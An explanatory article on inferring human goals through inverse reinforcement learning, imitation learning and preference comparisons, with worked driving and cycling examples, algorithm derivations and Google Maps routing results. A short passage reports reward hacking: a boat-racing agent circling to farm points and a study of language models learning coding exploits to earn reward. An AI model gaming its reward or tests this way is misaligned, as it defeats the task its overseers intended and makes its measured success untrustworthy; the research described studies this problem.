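# Inverse reinforcement learning and learning from demonstrations as ways of inferring what humans want

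## Demonstrations, rewards and the problem of inferring a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. This record, called a demonstration, contains the situations the person faced and the actions they took. From it, IRL produces a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number representing how much the person wants it. The method is called "inverse" because it reverses reinforcement learning, in which an engineer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Related methods infer the reward from other evidence, such as a person's choice between two chatbot answers, and often store it in a neural network called a reward model.

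### A drive home as a decision problem

A woman drives home from work every evening. At each junction, her *state* consists of her position, the time and the traffic ahead. She chooses an *action*, such as turning left, and a *transition* to a new state follows. The transition is partly random, because she may meet a jam on the way to the next junction. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, then the states, actions and transition probabilities, together with a reward function, form a Markov decision process. Her *policy* is the rule that determines her action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

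She cares about the journey as a whole, so the quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest average return over the random variation in traffic.

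Suppose a driver's discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, getting home is worth 10, a stretch of quiet road costs 1 and a jammed stretch costs 3. The main road has two jammed stretches and the back road has three quiet ones. The main road gives −3 − 2.7 + 8.1 = 2.4, and the back road gives −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, so she should take the back road. IRL instead infers the costs from her choice. An observer who sees her take the back road every evening, knows all the other numbers and assumes she picks the better route can conclude that a jammed stretch costs her more than about 1.85, but not how much more. If it cost less than that, the main road would be better.

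Google Maps has applied the same kind of inference to real journeys. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

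Anyone can write the reward for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for most things people do at home, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers often spend much effort adjusting a reward until the best policy under it performs the task they had in mind.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of a reward that missed its purpose. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would track racing well enough to train on. The trained program instead steered into an isolated lagoon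 and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program's average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

The learning itself had worked. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for hitting blocks along the track changed which policy was optimal, so circling was the best thing to do under that score. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Clark and Amodei argued that designers use proxies all the time because the real aim is often hard or impossible to write down. Even a proxy that works can leave something out. Lap time, for example, leaves out whatever else human drivers consider. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 experiment in which racing programs trained on lap time matched human speed but handled the car in a fundamentally different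 way.

Programs do not always exploit the gap between a proxy and its purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, built to study language models that learn to earn reward by cheating. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce the cheating, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise it from one problem to another. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that good behaviour in training is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

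### Copying the demonstrator

In its post, OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so a program that copied them would try to finish it too.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to copy a demonstrator. It is a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Each example is a state labelled with the action the person took, and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to those actions, without ever inferring a reward. The method can pick up skills that are hard to describe, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup, an example from the robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026). The survey also notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which competing reinforcement-learning methods failed.

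When the copy acts on its own, its first small error takes it to a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next action is less reliable, so errors can compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still in states that the expert visits, the chance that it errs at least once in a task of $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After an error, it may get every remaining step wrong, of which there are at most $T$, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

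Ross and colleagues showed the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, a program learned to steer from a human's laps, but it kept falling off however many laps they added. The laps were all similar, and because the human stayed on the track, they rarely showed how to get back to the middle from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right up against one.

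Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive and asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reaches. The answers are added to the training data and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The bound also improves to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can increase the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger requires the expert to stay available throughout training.

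The $T^2$ formula does not settle how badly errors compound in general. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the number of demonstrations a copy needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. The result requires training with the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action), a fixed range for the total reward, and a class of policies that is not too complex and contains the expert's own. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

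Imitation can also fail when actions vary continuously, like the force in a robot's joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic expert can perform exponentially worse when it acts than in training, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two possible environments, and a policy that matches the demonstrations closely enough in both will destabilise one of them. The result also applies to IRL if the learner can't interact further with its environment, so inferring a reward doesn't solve the problem by itself.

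Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that errors no longer grow exponentially in stable systems if the policy chooses a sequence of several actions and carries it out before choosing again. In systems without this stability, adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations helps because the record then includes recoveries, and the expert isn't needed afterwards.

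### What a reward adds to a copy

Compounding error is therefore a weaker reason to infer rewards than it once seemed. A better reason is that a reward can still be used when circumstances change. If roadworks close the back road, a copy of the driver's turns is useless, but someone who knows what she dislikes about traffic can plan her a new route. A reward can also correct mistakes that cloning would repeat. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even a perfect copy reproduces the demonstrator's imperfections, which may not reflect the policy they intended.

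Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 test by Fu, Luo and Levine in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned from demonstrations how to move, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. A policy learned by matching the expert's behaviour failed completely. Using a reward inferred by the researchers' own method, the ant developed a new crawling gait that was not in any demonstration.

Economists want to infer preferences, not just patterns of behaviour, for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past sales reveal little about what a tax cut would do. In another study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish car owners want and then computed how they would behave under other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens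 better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

Even so, an inferred reward may not transfer to a new setting. The guarantee behind the ant's reward holds only when each action has one certain outcome and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward inferred from city driving may combine what drivers want with how city traffic flows, and a car using it could then fail in the countryside, much as one using a cloned policy would.

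### Two aims that need different things

IRL serves two purposes, and they set very different standards for the inferred reward. One is to acquire a skill, for which the reward only needs to produce good behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. For example, if a program infers that a driver takes the back road for its scenery, when she actually takes it to avoid traffic jams, it will still drive her home the way she likes.

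When the purpose is instead to find out what a person wants, the same mistake matters a great deal. A program that wrongly inferred she wanted the scenery would send her along the coast even when the coast road was jammed. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferred preferences need only aid imitation when imitation is the goal, but must capture a person's true intentions as faithfully as possible when the goal is to understand their preferences. Success at imitation is therefore poor evidence that a method has correctly inferred what someone wants.

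### The behavioural model and what the learner already knows

To infer what a person wants from their actions, every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the person's reward function leads to what they do. The calculation about the drive home assumed that the driver takes the route with the highest return. If she takes the back road out of habit, or hasn't heard that the jam has cleared, we can't draw the same conclusion about how much she minds jams. A common, weaker assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. Skalse and Abate regard all such models as crude. They write that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, so in practice the model will always be wrong to some degree.

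An observer also uses prior knowledge, which is what it already believes about people and the world before it sees a particular person's demonstrations or feedback. Anyone who has sat in traffic, for example, can guess why a driver avoids the main road. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir expressed this idea mathematically by combining prior beliefs about rewards with evidence from an expert's actions. Their method gives a probability for each possible reward function instead of a single answer.

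Any one person's demonstrations lack most of that kind of knowledge, and text is one place to look for it. Unsupervised learning means learning to predict data, such as the next word of a document, without labels for what anyone wants. Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, does this with a very large body of writing, much of it about people and their reasons.

### Where the idea came from

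Economists were inferring preferences from choices, an approach they called revealed preference, well before machine learning researchers took up the problem. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given rule for controlling a linear system is optimal under some cost function, a problem now called inverse optimal control. In 1987, John Rust's dynamic choice models extended the economists' methods from single decisions to sequences, in which people consider how each choice will affect later ones. When two people in the same situation choose differently, Rust's approach attributes the difference to factors that they can see but the researcher cannot.

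Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, partly in the hope of recovering the rewards behind human and animal behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which formulates the problem for Markov decision processes and names both of the aims above, producing skilled behaviour and discovering what a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell recognised that many rewards fit any one policy, so they favoured a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The economists and the computer scientists worked largely apart for years afterwards, but Rawat and Rust show that they arrived at the same formula for how likely a person is to make each choice.

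## How a reward is computed from demonstrations

Most IRL algorithms repeat the same four steps, which Brown lists in the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*: guess a reward function, find the best policy under it, compare that policy with the demonstrations, and change the reward to make the two more alike. The algorithms differ in how they measure similarity and how they choose among rewards that fit equally well. Each of the main algorithms fixed a fault in an earlier one, and a small example can show most of these faults.

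A cyclist can ride to work over a hill in 10 minutes or around it on a flat road in 14. Suppose each minute reduces his reward by 0.5, the hill reduces it by a further $w$, and there is no discounting. The total reward is $-5-w$ for the hilly road and $-7$ for the flat one. He takes the flat road on 80 per cent of days. How large is $w$?

### The widest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Let the vector $R$ list the reward of each state, let the matrix $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under action $a$, and write $a_1$ for whichever action the demonstrator takes in a state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out their central result. The demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

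$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the demonstrator's expected return from each state. So the condition means that no other action would lead, on average, to a better next state.

A reward of zero everywhere always passes the test, because every policy then earns the same total. Ng and Russell ruled out such answers by preferring rewards that give the widest margin between the demonstrated action and the next best one. They capped the rewards so that the margin could not grow without limit, and penalised the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which pushes the reward in most states to exactly zero. The margin and the penalty both fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea by requiring a wider margin for policies that differ more from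 the expert's.

The method fails for the cyclist because he uses both roads. An optimal rider takes the flat road every day if $w$ is above 2 and the hill every day if $w$ is below 2. He would use both only if they were exactly equal, so the observer has to conclude that $w = 2$, and would conclude the same if the cyclist took the flat road on 8 per cent of days instead of 80. At $w = 2$ the gap between the two actions is zero, which leaves nothing to maximise. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this problem arises quite often. Demonstrators are imperfect, and the observer's description of the world usually omits something the demonstrators can see.

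### Matching what the expert accumulates

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by not trying to find the right reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of a state, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In highway driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The hard part is choosing the weights. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well.

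A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's expected return is just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose that a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. For any weights of total size at most 1,

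$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon.$$

Two drivers who spend the same time in each lane and hit the same number of cars get the same score from any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. A learner that nearly matches the expert on these features therefore does almost as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, whatever they are.

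The algorithm reaches such a policy as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a suitable mixture of the collected policies comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert. To follow the mixture, the agent picks one policy at random, using the mixture's weights, at the start of each trip and keeps it for the whole trip. With $k$ features, $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough to guarantee this closeness to the expert with probability $1-\delta$. This number does not depend on the number of states, so a large road network needs no more demonstrations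 than a small one if the same few features describe both.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the alternatives needed. But the alternatives were weak. One of them copied the expert's actions directly and moved at random in any cell the expert had not visited.

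In a second test, one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad, and the algorithm reproduced all five. It gave hitting a car a weight of −0.077 for the "nice" driver, whose priority was to avoid collisions, and +0.234 for the "nasty" driver, who tried to hit as many cars as possible. Most of the weights make sense, but they don't reflect all of the demonstrator's preferences. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, yet the weights for those lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

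The cyclist example shows how wrong the weights can be. The two features are minutes and hills, and both weights are unknown. The cyclist averages 13.2 minutes and 0.2 hills a day. The algorithm starts from the policy of always taking the flat road, which gives 14 minutes and no hills. Compared with that policy, the cyclist has 0.8 fewer minutes and 0.2 more hills, so the first set of weights penalises minutes and rewards hills. The best policy under those weights takes the hill every day. A mixture of 80 per cent flat and 20 per cent hilly matches the cyclist exactly, so the algorithm stops. It has reproduced his behaviour, but the only reward it used includes a bonus for climbing.

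Ziebart and colleagues objected that feature matching does not determine a unique behaviour or reward. Many policies, or mixtures of policies, produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them.

### Boltzmann rationality and Bayesian IRL

Both methods lack an account of why someone would take the worse road on some days. Boltzmann rationality supplies one. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return that a person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The probability that they take the action is

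$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

This is the *softmax* rule. $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to choosing the best action every time. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, the choice between two actions is nearly even when their values are close and becomes nearly certain as the difference grows.

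With $\beta = 1$, the cyclist's odds of taking the flat road are $e^{-7}/e^{-5-w} = e^{w-2}$. The observed odds are 80 to 20, so

$$w - 2 = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad w = 3.39.$$

At a penalty of 0.5 per minute, the hill is as bad as 6.8 minutes of riding. With the method that assumed perfect choice, we could conclude only that it was as bad as 4 minutes.

This answer depends on the assumption that each minute lowers the reward by 0.5. If the observer had assumed 1 instead, the same choices would give $w = 5.39$, and the hill would be as bad as 5.4 minutes. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so choosing a value for a minute also means assuming how consistent the cyclist is. The observer could test this assumption by watching the cyclist choose between two flat roads of 10 and 14 minutes. A cyclist who loses 0.5 a minute would take the shorter one 88 per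 cent of the time.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this rule with prior knowledge. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a reward function $R$ after the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}.$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, and $Q^*$ is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally under $R$. Suppose the observer initially thought $w = 2$ and $w = 3.39$ equally likely, and has seen ten rides, eight of them flat. The second value is now about seven times as probable as the first. After a hundred rides in the same proportion, it is more than 200 million times as probable. The observer therefore remains unsure after the small sample, whereas the earlier methods would have returned a single answer from either sample. The prior matters most when the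 data are lopsided. If all ten rides were flat, the fit to the choices would keep improving as $w$ rose towards infinity, and only the prior would limit the estimate.

No computer can check every possible reward function, so the method draws a sample of them. In the procedure Brown describes, each step randomly proposes a reward near the current one. If the new reward is more probable given the demonstrations, the method moves to it. If it is less probable, the method moves to it with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the current one's. Over a long run, the method visits rewards in proportion to their probability. A program can use the spread of the sampled rewards to judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations, or to choose what to ask about next.

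Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. According to Rawat and Rust, it returns the single most probable reward under a prior in which most rewards are expected to be zero, though Ng and Russell did not state this prior.

Ziebart and colleagues found a fault in how this model treats journeys with several choices. For example, three equally good routes might lead from A to B, one by its own road and two by a shared road that forks later. The two roads out of A are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. It then divides the shared road's 50 per cent equally at the fork, so the three routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent. On the way back the routes fork in different places, so the percentages change even though people's preferences are the same. In longer journeys, the route with the highest reward may not be the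 most probable one.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues removed this dependence on forks by giving probabilities to whole routes. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the predicted feature totals match the observed ones. Many probability distributions over routes meet it, and they chose the one with the most *entropy*, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. Any other choice would favour some routes for reasons that the features do not supply. When each action has a certain outcome, the result is

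$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{route})}}{Z},$$

where $f$ counts the features along the route, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, so each of the three between A and B gets a third. A route worth 1 more than another is $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely.

The same weights also make the demonstrations as probable as possible under this formula, which gives a simple way to find them:

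1. Choose starting weights.
2. Solve for the policy that the weights imply. Working backwards from the destination, compute for each state the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the ways of finishing from there. The probability of an action is the share of that sum that runs through it.
3. Run the policy forwards from the start to find how often it visits each state, and from that the expected count of each feature.
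4. Move each weight by the gap between the observed and the expected count, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha(f_{\text{observed}} - f_{\text{expected}})$.
5. Repeat until the gap is close to zero.

The backward pass in step 2 saves the algorithm from listing every route, a task that grows exponentially with the length of the journey.

If the cost of the cyclist's hill starts at $w = 2$, both roads are worth −7, so the model predicts that he climbs the hill on half of all days. He actually climbs it on a fifth of them, which leaves a gap of $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. With a step size of 1, this gap is added to the hill's reward, $-w$, which raises the cost to $w = 2.3$. The model now predicts the hill on 43 per cent of days, and the next two steps raise $w$ to 2.53 and then 2.70. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 20 per cent, and $w$ converges to 3.39,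 the answer that the log-odds gave directly.

When outcomes are certain, the problem is convex. It has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best weights from any starting point. The search in Bayesian IRL lacks that guarantee. At the solution, the feature totals match those of the demonstrations, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance still applies. The all-zero reward is also no longer a problem, because under this model it predicts that the cyclist uses both roads equally, and he does not. Other ambiguities remain, including potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the behaviour.

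Giving equally good routes equal probability is an assumption about people. If two of the three routes from A to B differ only in which side of a square they follow, many drivers would think of them as one route, and the 50, 25, 25 split would describe those drivers better. The choice between the two models therefore depends partly on how people see their options.

### Chance, and the economists' version

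When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 formula relies on an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. This approximation overestimates people's fondness for gambles. Suppose one road has a certain reward of −2, and another has a reward of 0 or −4 with equal probability. Their average rewards are equal, but the model weights each action by the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$. The lucky outcome dominates that average, so the model predicts that a driver will take the gamble 79 per cent of the time. If a driver actually splits her trips evenly, fitting the model to her trips will wrongly suggest that she dislikes the risky road.

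In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced the entropy of whole routes with *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices and leaves out the randomness in the world. Maximising it gives back the softmax rule, with a modified $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The logarithm of the sum is a "soft" version of the maximum. It is close to the best action's value when that action is much better than the others, and higher when several actions are nearly as good. The gamble and the certain cost now have equal $Q$ and equal probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls this the most popular formulation of IRL.

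John Rust brought almost exactly the same model to economics in the 1980s. In his version, a term $\varepsilon(a)$ added to $Q(s,a)$ represents the factors hidden from the researcher, and the person always picks the option with the highest total. If the hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a long right tail, the researcher's best prediction of the choice is the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust show that the soft equation for $V$ is also the same. The economists' standard procedure has the same two loops, an outer one that adjusts the reward and an inner one that solves for the policy.

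The two fields interpret the randomness differently. An economist would say that the cyclist took the hill on a fifth of days because he was late or wanted the exercise, and that each choice was right for that day. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, those rides were errors. In the maximum entropy model, a spread of choices is either a modelling convenience or something people value for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of their own behaviour. All three interpretations give $w = 3.39$, but they have different implications for whether a helper who closed the hilly road would benefit the cyclist.

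### Training a reward against a discriminator

Each step of the maximum entropy loop requires solving the whole decision problem, with known transition probabilities and a list of all the states. The states of a robot arm with continuous joint angles can't be listed. Rawat and Rust describe how Finn, Levine and Abbeel addressed this in 2016 with guided cost learning. This method replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, estimates the expected counts from sampled behaviour instead of computing them exactly, and trains the policy for only a few steps between changes to the reward.

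Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in the same year, does away with the explicit reward. It trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the *discriminator* $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the policy. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's:

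$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The last term rewards causal entropy. The method needs no transition probabilities, only samples of behaviour from the expert and the policy.

The discriminator looks like a reward function, since it gives high numbers to what the expert does. But its best possible value is

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a) + d_\pi(s,a)},$$

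where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ measure how often the expert and the policy are in state $s$ taking action $a$. Those frequencies depend on how the world works as well as on what the expert wants. A driver is often on the back road partly because of where the junctions are. And once the policy matches the expert, $D^*$ is one half everywhere, so the trained discriminator holds no preference at all.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward can be taken out of it afterwards:

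$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

When training succeeds, $D$ is again one half everywhere, but here that means $e^f = \pi(a \mid s)$, or $f = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Under the softmax rule, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same form as $f$. So $g$ can converge to the reward $r$ and $h$ to $V$, the value of being in a particular place given the layout of this world. For the driver, $g$ would represent her dislike of jams, and $h$ the advantage of being near the turning for the back road. Only $g$ would be kept for use in a new city, because $h$ depends on the layout of the old one.

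The ant with two disabled legs tested this idea, with GAIL producing the policy that failed and AIRL producing the reward that still worked. The separation also explains why AIRL's guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward may also depend on the action, a change in $g$ can offset a change in $h$, and the training data are not enough to separate the two.

Extra knowledge about the situation can sometimes settle the division. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction online in instalments and decide after each one whether to continue. A reader who stops gets nothing further from the story, so the researchers set the reward for stopping, and the value of everything after it, to zero. This gave them a fixed reference point for all the other values. A model fitted to one group of readers accurately predicted how a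 second group's behaviour changed in a field experiment, which is better evidence of transfer to people than the ant example provides.

### Results on real roads

Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum entropy method on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each of the road network's more than 300,000 segments by its type, speed and number of lanes, and counted the turns between segments. They used a fifth of the usable trips to fit one set of weights for all the drivers. For each of the other 7,403 trips, they gave the program the start and destination and had it predict the route.

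On average, 78.8 per cent of the predicted route's distance matched the real route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a prediction that took the fastest roads. Rawat and Rust overstate this result by reporting that the model predicted nearly 80 per cent of paths correctly. Even if a prediction counts as correct when at least 90 per cent of the distance matches, the model got 53 per cent of trips right.

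*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) is a far larger study, using two weeks of trips and a map with about 200 million states. The researchers needed a reward rather than a copied policy because a policy has to cover every pairing of a location with a destination, whereas a reward is one number for each stretch of road. Google can compute those numbers in advance, and an ordinary route-finding program can then use them for any request.

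Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, combines several of the earlier methods. It assumes that a traveller chooses among all possible routes over the next $H$ steps with softmax probabilities, and beyond that takes the best one. With $H = 0$ it reduces to a version of maximum margin, with $H = 1$ to Bayesian IRL's model of choice, and with no limit on $H$ to maximum entropy. Setting $H = 10$ gave the best routes and also trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, in detail nearby and roughly further off, but accuracy on routes is weak evidence for a theory of how people think.

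Both studies compared several methods, so readers can check whether each repair improved predictions. The Google figures below cover driving in nine test areas. The simple reward is a weighted sum of road features, and the largest reward adds a neural network and a separate number for every stretch of road.

| Method | Pittsburgh: trips at least 90% matched | Google: exact matches, simple reward | Google: exact matches, largest reward |
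|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 43.1% | 40.3% | – |
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | – | 42.7% | – |
| Maximum margin | 46.6% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL's choice model | 50.8% | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0% | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | – | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Modelling choices as imperfect rather than perfect clearly improved results. With the simple reward, maximum margin did slightly worse on Google's roads than penalties set by hand. The later repair of the fault with forking routes made much less difference, about two points in Pittsburgh and almost none at Google. With the largest reward, Bayesian IRL's model even did slightly better than maximum entropy for mopeds and scooters.

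The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality that Rawat and Rust cite is a relative increase in how often the predicted route matched the traveller's own from end to end. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 per cent with the hand-set penalties to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The 24.1 per cent gain is for two-wheelers, and only in the test areas, because Google had no worldwide data for them. The overlap between the predicted and the real route, a more forgiving measure, rose from 69 to 72 per cent for cars worldwide. Nobody asked the travellers which route they would have preferred. The trips also came from people who had navigation running, so the app was already suggesting a route while they made the choices that Barnes and colleagues learned from.

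Much of the gain came from the size of the reward function. In the test areas, the simple reward added about 3 points to the hand-set baseline, and the largest added nearly 8. Most of the largest reward's 360 million parameters are separate numbers for stretches of road, and some of these have little to do with what travellers want. In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-set penalties sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and because the algorithm could change only the reward, it accounted for their choice by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. This improved the routes, but the large reward makes up for an error in the map and doesn't mean that drivers especially like that stretch.

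## How a reward is computed from comparisons and other feedback

All the methods above need somebody who can perform the task. Almost anyone can watch two video clips of a one-legged robot and pick the one that looks more like a backflip, even though nobody can demonstrate the movement with that robot. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using only such judgments. They collected 900 of them in less than an hour.

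### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get a reward from judgments like these, assume that each clip has a total reward $r$ and that people usually, but not always, pick the clip with more of it:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the softmax rule again, with two options and $\beta = 1$. If the rewards are equal, each clip has a 50 per cent chance of being picked. If the gap is 1, people pick the clip with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions,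 and researchers can put the zero point anywhere.

The reward model's network gives each clip a score. Training again uses the logarithmic loss, this time on the probability that the network gave to the person's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))}}.$$

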